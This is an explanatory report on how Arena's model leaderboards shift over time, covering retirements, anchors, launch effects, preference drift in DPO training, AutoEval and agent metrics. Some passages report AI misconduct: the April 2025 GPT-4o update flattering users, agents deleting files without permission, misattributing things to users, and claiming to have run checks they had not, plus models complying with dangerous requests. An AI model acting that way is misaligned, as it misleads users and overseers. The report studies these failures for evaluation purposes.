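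The policy at the time allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models existed in the same series "and/or" if more than three companies offered better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody could check how Arena applied these conditions. The policy didn't define a series, and many of the models ran on the site for free, so it was unclear which prices counted.

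A retired model's votes reflect how it did on the prompts people sent while it was active. To show how this can distort a ranking, the researchers simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on task 1 and the next 1,000 mostly on task 2. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other D retired after the first 1,000 battles. Retiring D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C.

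The results between B and D show why. B had a 90% chance of beating D on task 1 but only a 20% chance on task 2. If they meet equally often on both tasks, B wins 55% of the time, which is a lead of 35 points. If D is retired before task 2 arrives, the record shows B winning 90% of the time, a lead of 382 points. The scores are then fitted to this old result together with B's newer ones against A and C, so the scores of A and C move too.

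The researchers chose these win rates to make the problem visible, and few real models reverse so completely. In the earlier example of Russian prompts on Arena, the shift made a difference of only about 7 points. The simulation shows that retiring models can change a ranking, but not how much this has happened on Arena.

Retiring models can also split the rest into groups that never meet, directly or through shared opponents, and the votes then contain no information about which group is better. Even when two groups do meet, the fit gives definite ratings only if each group has won at least once against the other. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, seven models played 2,000 battles. The ranking was correct when all pairs could meet, but four models were ranked in the wrong places when the researchers restricted the pairings.

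Arena is unlikely to split into separate groups like this as long as it keeps the old votes, since each new model meets models that have already met older ones. Arena does keep them, and explained in August 2025 that battles against retired models still count in the calculation because they contain information about the models that remain. The vote totals it displays used to leave out these battles but now include them.

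In response to the study, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* announced a public list of models retired from battles, starting on 15 June 2025, and the current policy still refers to such a list. The reasons for retirement remain flexible. For example, Arena may retire a model if it is no longer available, if its series has a newer model, or if several companies offer cheaper models with strictly better scores. The current policy no longer includes the thresholds of 3,000 votes and three companies.

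Retiring models that appear worse than cheaper competitors also creates a selection effect. Among equally good models, those with unlucky votes are more likely to be retired, and their scores then have little chance to recover because the models receive no new votes. This error is the reverse of the winner's curse and lasts longer, since a lucky new model keeps collecting votes that correct its score.

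### When the anchor retires

To chart scores over time, LMArena used Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B as an anchor, fixing its score at 1114 in every calculation. LMArena described the resulting scores as comparable across periods. An anchor keeps its score even after the site stops showing it to voters, so retiring it causes no visible break in the chart. But voters can then no longer compare new models with it directly, so the site has to estimate the difference in scores indirectly, through comparisons with other models.

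Suppose model B once led the anchor, model A, by 100 points, and a new model C now leads B by 50. The fit puts C 150 points above A. The 100 points reflect the voters and prompts of an earlier period, and the 50 reflect today's. If today's voters compared A and C directly, the gap might be quite different.

The uncertainty also grows with the number of steps. If nine generations separate a new model from the anchor and each gap has an independent standard error of 5 points, the total has a standard error of 15. The gap between two current models that meet often can still be precise, so comparing today's leaders hardly depends on the anchor. The anchor matters much more when comparing a score from 2024 with one from 2026.

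Errors add up faster when they all point the same way. Suppose each generation is compared with the previous one only during the newer model's launch period, when a launch advantage makes it look 5 points better than it is. If the older model is then retired, no later votes correct the error. After ten generations, the newest model's lead over the oldest is 50 points too large. As in chess, a small bias in how newcomers enter the pool could build up over the years into a large drift. Keeping a few old models in regular battles would limit the drift, because new models could be compared with them directly, including after the launch period.

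An operator can also replace the anchor. If it fixes the new anchor at its current score, no other score moves on the day of the change, but the choice of anchor can affect scores later. If the new anchor is a recent release with a launch advantage of 10 points, its score can't fall as its early votes lose influence, so all the other scores rise by up to 10 points instead.

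## Do scores fall after launch?

Arena has marked, recalculated or restricted the launch scores of several models because its operators expect scores to change after a release. But it has published few before-and-after figures, and there seems to be no published study of how much new models' scores fall on average. The direct evidence for a launch advantage comes from a few cases, most of which have other possible explanations.

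### How novelty could influence an anonymous vote

Voters could favour a new model if they found out which one it was. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model, which often works. Singh and colleagues did this to identify who had made Arena's unnamed models. Arena filters out conversations in which users try this, along with any associated conversations. In January 2026 it began applying the filter more consistently across all votes.

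A few leaks could still matter if they mostly involve one model. Suppose leaks slip past the filter in 1% of a new model's battles, and the voters in those battles always choose the new model. Its win rate against an equally good opponent rises from 50% to 50.5%, which adds 3.5 points to its score. If this happens in 5% of its battles during launch week, the gain is 17 points.

The filter checks for questions about a model's identity, so it can't catch voters who recognise a model by its style. Arena gives people practice at recognising models, because it reveals the names after every vote. In LMArena's data from 2025, about 30% of votes came from people who had already seen at least one pair of names in the same conversation, and one conversation contained 118 votes. How often voters guess correctly is unknown, but Arena could find out by asking a sample of them to name the models before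 it reveals the names.

A release can also change who votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* estimates the sudden change in "both are bad" votes on pairs of frozen models at each date when a new top-rated model first appeared on Arena. Pairs that include the new model have no earlier votes to compare with, so the estimates reflect how people judged older models.

| New top-rated model | Arrival | Change in "both are bad" (percentage points) | Standard error |
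|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | November 2023 | +1.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | April 2024 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental | July 2024 | +1.1 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | August 2024 | +8.7 | 0.5 |

The largest jump came when traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. The prompts, the site or the regular voters probably changed too, because new visitors are unlikely to have caused the jump alone. If they accounted for all the extra battles, they cast about 23% of the votes and would have had to reject both answers 38 percentage points more often than everyone else.

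A jump like this would tend to lower a strong new model's score, because Arena counts a rejection as a tie. If the share of decisive votes falls by 8.7 percentage points from its 2024 average of 63.5%, the lead of a model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes shrinks from about 75 rating points to 64. The model's score would then rise as rejections returned to normal, whereas people usually expect scores to fall after a launch.

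Voters may also like an unfamiliar style without knowing or caring which model wrote the answer. Evidence on this is scarce. LMArena found in 2025 that the effects of length and formatting on votes were fairly stable over time, so voters as a group were not quickly tiring of long answers or bullet points. But those measurements don't cover tone, humour or how an answer opens, and people can tire of one model's habits while the average preference stays stable.

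### Scores that Arena marked or recalculated

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested anonymously before release, saying that the prompts and votes may change once a model is public. For example, IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash entered the text leaderboard in eighth place in September 2026 with a preliminary score of 1494.

The label depends on when the votes were cast, so a model that Arena begins testing on release day doesn't get it, even if enthusiasts cast most of its first votes. Once a model has enough post-release votes to lose the label, Arena could publish separate scores from the votes cast before and after release. Comparing these scores across models would show whether scores usually fall and by how much.

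Arena came closer to describing a launch effect in the case of gpt-image-2, OpenAI's image generator. On 21 April 2026, Arena (2026) announced that the model led its text-to-image leaderboard with a score of 1512, 242 points ahead of the next model. According to Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026), this was the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. On 5 May, Arena updated the score and said it now reflected the site's "full user base" and that scores stabilise as more of the public uses a model.

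This explanation implies that the first score came from a narrower group of users. But Arena's changelog doesn't include who they were, the new score or whether the model went up or down. A sizeable fall could reflect only a small change in opinion. A 242-point lead means winning about 80% of battles, and if the wider public chose the model 77% of the time, the lead would shrink to 210 points. The model would still be far ahead, so launch enthusiasm is unlikely to explain its first place.

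Arena's third intervention came on 12 July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the leaderboards for code, vision, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason or figures, but 1 July was the day Anthropic restored access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to it.

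The restored service also had a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one.

Outside tests found the expected effect. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the restored model solved 54.8% of the tasks on a software engineering benchmark, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. Fable 5's results had hardly changed on professional services tasks.

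If Arena had kept counting the June votes, Fable 5's coding score might have drifted down over the summer as new votes came in. This would have looked like fading novelty, but the change in the service could have caused it without any change in the voters. Restricting the votes by date was therefore a sensible correction. Arena's note doesn't mention the text leaderboard, so the text score may still combine votes on both versions of the service.

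The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score taken with them in place describes a system that may later change. For this purpose, a model is frozen only if its weights, its filters and the rules for passing requests to another model all stay the same.

### Following a few models for months

Published leaderboards allow a rough check. IT之家's weekly summaries give text scores for several models at different dates in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, serves here as an older reference:

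| Model | 2 August | 6 September | 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 1505 | 1505 | 1503 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1496 | 1480 | 1484 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 1485 | 1489 | 1488 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max joined the leaderboard in fifth place on 2 August. Five weeks later it had lost 16 points, while Opus 4.6 had lost none. It had regained four points by late November. If Arena kept the early votes in the calculation, a score based only on the later votes would have been more than 16 points below the debut score in September.

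Chance could explain this if the first score rested on the minimum of 1,000 votes, which gives an interval of about ±20, but is an unlikely explanation if it rested on 3,000, which gives about ±10. The model may also have changed. On 1 September Arena added a dated version, qwen3.8-max-0902, to its code leaderboard, so Alibaba was evidently updating the model that summer. It is unclear whether the undated name on the text leaderboard pointed to the new version.

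Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained four points in its first five weeks on the list and then lost one. However, IT之家 reported in mid-July that Kimi K3 had entered the top ten, while the August summary lists "kimi-k3-max" as a new entry in 13th place. If both names refer to the same model, the table omits its first weeks, when a launch advantage would have been largest.

Published scores give little information about recent votes. For example, Claude Fable 5's text score fell from 1509 to 1507 between early August and early September, while its votes rose from 17,799 to 27,189. Treating the score as an average of old and new votes gives a score of about 1503 for the 9,390 new votes, six points below the score for the old ones. The margin of error for that difference is about 10 points, before allowing for rounding in the published scores, so these figures can't establish whether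 the model had a launch advantage of several points.

In July 2025, LMArena charted the ratings of many models over time to look for changes in what people prefer. It concluded that other factors had also moved the scores, and named the new option to continue a conversation after voting as a main contributor. The charts grouped votes by date instead of by time since each model's release, so they could not isolate a launch advantage.

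### The tracker that seemed to show decline

In May 2026 a chart of Arena scores attracted attention on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, by the developer mayerwin, describes a common experience in which a company's best model feels amazing at launch but slightly off weeks later. The chart was meant to show whether this decline was real. It has one line per company, which tracks the company's highest-scoring model at each point in time. According to mayerwin, this makes the sudden jumps between generations and the "slow performance decays" easier to see.

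This design produces some decline by itself. A new model takes over the line only when its score passes the old model's, and that is more likely when its early votes are lucky. Suppose the old model's score is well established and the new model's first score has a standard error of 10 points:

| True lead of the new model | Chance that it takes over at once | Average overstatement if it does |
|---|---|---|
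| 0 points | 50% | 8 points |
| 10 points | 84% | 3 points |
| 20 points | 98% | 0.6 points |

When the new model is no better than the old one, the line jumps by 8 points on average and then falls back as more votes arrive. A clearly better model takes the lead even with average luck, so its first score on the line is close to its true score. Selection can therefore explain small declines after small improvements, but not a 20-point decline after a large improvement.

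The rule can also hide a decline. In early August 2026, versions of Anthropic's models held the top four places, within 12 points of each other. If the top score in such a close group falls, the line switches to another version before dropping far.

Several replies raised a different objection, that scores are relative. A reader called eis argued that when better models join, every existing model is "mathematically guaranteed" to lose points even if it hasn't changed. That is broadly right for running Elo but not for Arena's anchored Bradley-Terry fit. Another reader, TekMol, noted that the other companies' scores on the chart didn't drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. Others added that whether scores fall depends on the anchor, since replacing it with a better model can change the scale.

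Some readers suspected that companies secretly ran their models more cheaply after launch, for example by storing the weights with less precision. An OpenAI employee, tedsanders, replied that the company doesn't do this under heavy load or at particular times of day, though it does often adjust its ChatGPT and Codex products. The chart couldn't settle the matter because, as mayerwin noted, Arena mostly tests models through the interfaces that companies offer to programmers. Consumer apps may add long hidden instructions or use a different version of the model.

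Readers disagreed about what the chart showed. One saw decline only among American companies, a second saw it for most models, and a third saw scores that always went up. Mayerwin accepted that the chart would not show a decline shared by all models, and called the data the "least imperfect proxy" available. The best suggestion, from eis, was to use the raw results between two models over time and ignore new entrants.

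### A test by weeks since launch

That suggestion is the core of a proper test. Each model gets a constant score plus an extra amount that depends only on its age:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + f(age of A) − f(age of B)

Here f is the average launch advantage of models at a given age. If f is 0.10 in the first week and zero after three months, a new model's score starts about 17 points too high against old opponents and loses those extra points by the three-month mark.

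Votes can reveal a launch advantage only if its decline slows as a model ages. A and B age at the same rate, so if f fell by one point every week forever, the gap between them would never change. A novelty effect should fade more slowly over time, because people eventually get used to a model. The clearest comparisons are against models that have been public for at least six months, since their own launch advantages should have mostly gone.

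The analysis would then proceed as follows:

1. Choose models whose weights, filters and settings stayed the same, including models that launched far down the ranking.
2. Drop all votes from before the public release, so that the winner's curse can't look like a decline.
3. For each week since release, calculate the new model's results against the same older opponents, giving each opponent the same weight every week.
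4. Combine the results for coding, writing and other prompts in fixed shares, so that a change in the prompt mix can't move the total.
5. Repeat the calculation separately for first-time and returning voters.

If the decline disappears in step 4, the mix of prompts caused it. If the decline remains and is larger among returning voters, boredom with the model becomes a more plausible cause.

Data from one model are too noisy to show whether scores fall after launch. With 1,000 decisive votes a week, the standard error of a model's weekly score is about 11 points. Averaging the same week across 50 launches reduces this to about 1.6. The next table compares launch week with eight later weeks, each with the same number of votes. The last column gives the smallest true effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level.

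| Comparison | Standard error | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 11.6 points | 33 points |
| 50 launches | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| 50 launches, if the true launch advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 50 launches, difference in decline between first-time and other votes | 3.7 points | 10 points |

The last row assumes that 27% of votes are a voter's first, roughly the share in the 2023–24 data. An average launch advantage is much easier to detect than its cause. With this many votes per model, a study would need about 215 launches to detect a 5-point difference between the two groups of voters.

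Events that affect many votes at once could make the real errors larger. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, allowing for shocks that affected all votes in a week raised the standard error of the trend in rejections from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. Choices between two answers may be less sensitive to such shocks than rejections are. Still, 50 launches spread over a year would be stronger evidence than 50 launches within two months.

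Arena added more than 20 models to its text leaderboard in August and September 2026 alone, so there are enough launches to study. But the closest published analyses address other questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of models by calendar month and sorted the models by strength. Bakshi and colleagues examined launch timing, but only to check that it didn't explain why votes between related models are so one-sided.

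Researchers could run much of the test on the public record that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used. It contains times, voter identifiers and prompt categories. More than 30 frozen models that joined between January and June 2024 appear in it at least 10,000 times each. Llama 3 70B averaged about 10,700 battles a week, enough to reduce the error in its weekly score to about 4 points. Researchers would need to check each model's release date, because the model may have first appeared on Arena before or after that date.

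The record has no prompt text, so prompts could have changed within a category undetected. It also ends in August 2024, before Arena introduced the preliminary label and the option to continue a conversation after voting. The 2025 release has the full text but too few votes per model, and the main fields LMArena lists for it identify conversations rather than voters. A test on recent models that also separates first-time from returning voters would need data Arena hasn't published.

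## Drifting preferences in alignment training and evaluation

Companies also use people's votes to train AI models. If tastes change while the votes come in, a leaderboard score may end up a few points off, and a model trained on the same votes may learn to behave in ways people no longer like.

The usual method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a company uses their choices to train a reward model, an AI model that gives each answer a number called a reward. This training usually relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses for its scores.

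A leaderboard gives each competitor one score, but a reward model scores each answer to each prompt, including answers that nobody has voted on. The company then trains its main model to increase

average reward − τ × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities of writing different answers have changed, and a smaller τ allows more change. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model directly to be more likely to write the answers people chose. Both methods normally assume stationarity, meaning that people's preferences don't change over time.

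### Pooling votes from different dates

Suppose an assistant can answer a prompt either warmly or bluntly. At first 70% of voters prefer the warm answer, but later only 40% do. If 80% of the votes are early ones, 64% of all votes go to the warm answer. The fitted reward for the warm answer is then 0.58 higher than for the blunt one, although fitting only the later votes would make it 0.41 lower.

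Training magnifies this error. If the original model writes both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the formula is at its maximum when the model gives 315 warm answers for every blunt one. With the later votes alone, the maximum would be at 58 blunt answers for every warm one. Companies usually stop training before this point, but the model still moves in the wrong direction.

A change in the prompt mix harms a reward model less than it harms a leaderboard. If the share of coding prompts triples, the better answer to any particular prompt is still the better one. However, an old reward model was trained on few examples of newly popular kinds of prompts, and its mistakes on them matter more as those prompts become common.

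Labels such as "acceptable" are more vulnerable to drift than choices between two answers. Suppose the chance that a voter accepts an answer is 1 / (1 + e^(standard − quality)). In 2024 the standard is 0, so 73% of voters accept an answer with a quality of 1. By 2026 the standard has risen to 1, so 73% of voters accept a newer model's answer with a quality of 2. The two answers look equally good in the pooled labels, but voters comparing them directly would choose the newer one 73% of the time.

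In a pairwise vote, the same voter judges both answers on the same day, so a standard that applies equally to both cancels out. This fits the Arena votes from 2024, when voters rejected both answers more and more often but chose the stronger model at a steady rate. Changes in what people think makes an answer better don't cancel out, as in the example of warmth and bluntness.

### Giving old votes less weight

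Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to changing preferences. Their method, which they first posted in July 2024, assumes that rewards vary over time, much as rating systems for tennis and Go let strength vary. It gives each vote the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step when the person voted, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the latest votes count in full and votes from 50 steps earlier count about 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

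In the example above, suppose 10,000 votes arrive evenly over 100 steps and tastes change after step 80:

| γ | Weight on votes since the change | Estimated preference for warmth | Equivalent number of equally weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 20% | 64% | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 51% | 3,900 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 44% | 1,900 |

The true figure is now 40%. A stronger discount brings the estimate closer to 40% but also makes it noisier. If tastes had never changed, the discount would only add noise.

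Son and colleagues first tested non-stationary DPO on artificial data in which preferences stayed constant for 33 steps, changed gradually for 33 and then stayed constant again. It predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO. A method that dropped old votes eventually did about as well but needed more training.

They then trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on three sets of data with controlled drift:

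- **Survey opinions.** The preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO.
- **A change of judge.** One reward model chose the better answers until step 51, 66 or 81, and another chose them afterwards. The researchers varied the share of training pairs on which the two disagreed from 50% to 100%. Up to 70%, both training methods did about equally well.
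- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured the more helpful answer and later the safer one. When this change was gradual, non-stationary DPO was over 10% more accurate.

When preferences changed suddenly, its advantage reached about 20% if the two sets of labels disagreed on most pairs and the change came late. In that case, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, because few of the votes reflected the new ones. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well.

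These tests show that discounting works when preferences change drastically, but real tastes are unlikely to reverse on most pairs of answers, given how steady choices on Arena were in 2024. In the third experiment, the researchers also set γ for sudden changes using a formula that requires the date of the change, which a company would not know in advance. They measured whether the trained model ranked pairs of answers correctly, not whether people preferred what it wrote.

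Under simplifying assumptions, Son and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of votes, so halving it takes 16 times as many votes. When preferences don't change, standard methods need only four times as many. The best γ depends on how much preferences have changed in total, which the proof assumes is known.

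Arena's recent work deals with the same trade-off. In describing a reward model trained on past votes, Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and explains that training has to combine the breadth of old votes with the changes visible in recent ones, but it doesn't say how much weight each gets. Arena's research team has also trained image generators on 5 million votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit written criteria, which don't change when voters' tastes do (Arena, 2026). This method lifted one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard.

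### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

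Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.74. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.68, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the users' positive response against the testers' unease and decided to release the update.

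By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had shown that the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it was concerned about users' safety as well as their comfort, because people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A model that agrees with everything could harm users in a mental health crisis or make people emotionally dependent on it.

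OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process, and hands-on testing gets more weight.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

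OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case shows that people can approve of individual answers from a model whose overall behaviour is bad for them. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether the advice turned out well, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

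The case of ChatGPT's flattering update isn't by itself evidence of a novelty effect, because OpenAI published no ratings by day or by user. Users in the A/B test may have continued to like the flattery, and problems may have become visible only when the update reached all of ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million a week. The case also doesn't show that tastes had drifted, since OpenAI itself had changed the reward signals. Comparing daily results from the A/B test with those of users who had just received the new version could show whether the appeal faded.

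### AutoEval: a reward model as voter

Since 30 July 2026 Arena has published scores for new models before enough people have voted, using a method called AutoEval. A reward model trained on millions of past votes takes the place of the voters, and a ranking takes less than an hour. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take real prompts from recent battles, along with the answer that another model gave.
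2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and turn the difference into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the better answer gets 62% of the vote.
4. Combine these votes with people's votes on the other models and compute the scores as usual.

Arena labels such a score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at over 0.98. When two models were truly more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time, and it always did when the gap exceeded 15 points. First and second place on the text leaderboard were 7 points apart in November, so AutoEval may not reliably rank the top two correctly.

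Once trained, Arena's reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, however familiar the answer's style has become. But a frozen model's AutoEval score can change even if the reward model doesn't, because the prompts come from current battles and the votes on other models come from current visitors. The score can also change when Arena trains a new reward model on more recent votes.

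AutoEval could help detect a launch advantage because the reward model's scores don't change as a style becomes familiar. If new models typically scored higher in launch-week votes than in AutoEval, and the difference shrank over the following months, one possible explanation would be voters' response to newness. The researchers would have to use the same reward model and prompts throughout.

The training data for a reward model includes votes cast during earlier launch weeks. If voters in early 2026 liked a style because it was unfamiliar, a reward model trained on their votes will keep rewarding that style after people have tired of it. A company that uses this reward model to train its next model would pass on a preference that voters no longer have.

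Arena's test provides little evidence of how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. AutoEval launched three months after the last votes in the training data, so the models in the test were probably at most three months newer than that data. A longer test would use the April 2026 reward model to score models from spring 2027 and compare the results with votes from that spring.

Arena also suggests using AutoEval to choose promising models from a large pool before testing them with people. This could introduce a new kind of selection error, because a reward model may consistently overrate a certain kind of answer, and the variant with the highest AutoEval score is then likely to be one that benefits. Unlike the luck behind the winner's curse, this bias doesn't shrink with more data. Human votes after the release would correct the published score, but the company would already have chosen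 the model.

### Agent scores that changed with their definitions

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps using tools such as web search or a command line. Each user works with one randomly chosen model instead of comparing two answers. Arena (2026) originally combined five signals from these sessions, such as whether users confirmed that a task was done and whether they praised the model more often than they complained. By November it had dropped the signal that counted attempts to use tools that don't exist.

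In autumn 2026 Arena changed the definitions of two signals. Steerability had measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. This gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes in the first place, as Arena explained on 30 September. Suppose users correct model A in 10 of 100 turns and model B in 40, and A fixes 7 of its mistakes while B fixes 32:

| | Model A | Model B |
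|---|---|---|
| Corrections that led to a fix (old definition) | 70% | 80% |
| Turns that needed no correction | 90% | 60% |

Model B is ahead by the old definition, although its users had to correct it four times as often. Under the new definition, Arena evaluates every turn it can judge and penalises repeated corrections more than a mistake that the model fixes immediately. According to Arena, the newest leading models need fewer corrections than others, so the old definition left out one of their advantages.

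On 12 October Arena replaced its "bash recovery" signal with "bash reliability". Bash is a program for running text commands on a computer. The old signal counted how many turns a model needed to recover after a failed command, so it didn't cover sessions without failures. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. The new signal measures failures per command.

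Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes counted a search with no results as a failure and missed errors inside chains of commands. An AI judge now examines each command's purpose and result. Many models' scores shifted, although neither the models nor the sessions had changed.

Both new definitions seem better than the old ones, but scores from before and after the changes aren't comparable. Arena promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier dates, which would solve this problem. Without them, a chart of steerability could show the newest models improving suddenly at the end of September. A help page that Arena (2026) updated on 18 November also describes bash reliability in two ways. One passage refers to errors the agent causes, while another still uses the old definition, the number of retries after a failure.

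Agent scores can also move because Arena measures each model against the average model. Suppose ten models complete 60% of their tasks on average, and one of them completes 62%, so it scores +2. If a new model joins and completes 71%, the average rises to 61% and the older model's score falls to +1. An anchored Bradley-Terry fit would not cause this decline.

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight so that the agent ranking reflects current conditions. Non-stationary DPO uses the same idea. A launch advantage would therefore fade faster from an agent score than from a text score that counts all votes equally, but old conditions would be harder to reconstruct from the agent score.

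### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, measures how often agents fail in ways that users may not notice. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and looked for three kinds of failure:

- an unauthorised action, such as deleting files without permission
- a false attribution, in which the agent credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts
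- a deceptive completion, in which the agent reports a task as finished when it isn't

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the top-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena found that even the leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

Identifying these failures depends less on taste than voting does. An agent either ran a test or didn't, even if the user was happy with the result. An index of these failures could therefore reveal problems that user ratings miss, including some of those in the GPT-4o case.

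The sessions change even though the definitions may stay fixed. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that on 27 October, less than three weeks after the index appeared, Arena let users connect their Gmail, Google Drive and calendars to its agents. An agent with access to someone's email has more opportunities to exceed its permissions, so even a frozen model's failure rate could rise. Since Arena assigns models to sessions at random, comparing two models in the same weeks is still fair, but comparing October's rate with December's may not be.

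Small differences are also uncertain. If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. If a failure were observed in 1% of a model's sessions, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 0.7% or as high as 1.3%.

Arena used a different method for its first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox without internet access. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

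Arena can give the same 735 requests to next year's models, so new users or tools won't affect the results. The score still depends on how Arena counts failures. If a model fails a request by complying at least once in five attempts, the average rises from 15% to 28.8%. The score also depends on the AI models that grade the runs, and the requests may become less representative as people find new ways to misuse agents.

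### Current preferences or a fixed standard

The main argument for tracking current preferences is that an assistant should serve the people who use it now. Their tasks and expectations differ from those of users in 2023, and a test built on old prompts can miss the failures that matter most to them.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well old prompts predict failure rates in recent conversations. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final answers. They used an AI judge to check the answers for 19 kinds of failure, then compared the failure rates with those in recent ChatGPT conversations.

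The old prompts predicted the current rates to within a factor of 3.6 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, whose rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. The prompts also revealed a habit peculiar to GPT-5.1, which sometimes used web search as a calculator. For six kinds of agent-related failure, such as misreporting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short conversations and few tasks of this kind.

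A fixed standard lets evaluators compare models from different years and notice changes that all models share, which a ranking based on differences between models can't show. Some standards also shouldn't depend on what users currently like. If users got used to agents that exaggerate their success and stopped complaining, the exaggeration would still be a failure.

The models themselves may also change people's preferences. Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and they come to expect flattery and rate candid answers lower. A company that discounts old votes will then train its next model to flatter even more. Non-stationary DPO treats the newest preferences as the right ones, so it can't correct for this. Older votes or written rules would show what people wanted before.

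An evaluator can use both approaches and compare the results. For example, Arena could save its April 2026 reward model and a set of prompts with answers from frozen models. A year later, it could train a new reward model and score the saved answers with both. If the new one ranks them differently, the votes it was trained on probably reflect different tastes, though Arena should first train the same reward model twice to see how much the ranking varies by chance. Arena could also have the frozen models answer new prompts and score those answers with the old reward model. Any change in the ranking would then have to come from the prompts or from how companies run the models, because the reward model is the same.
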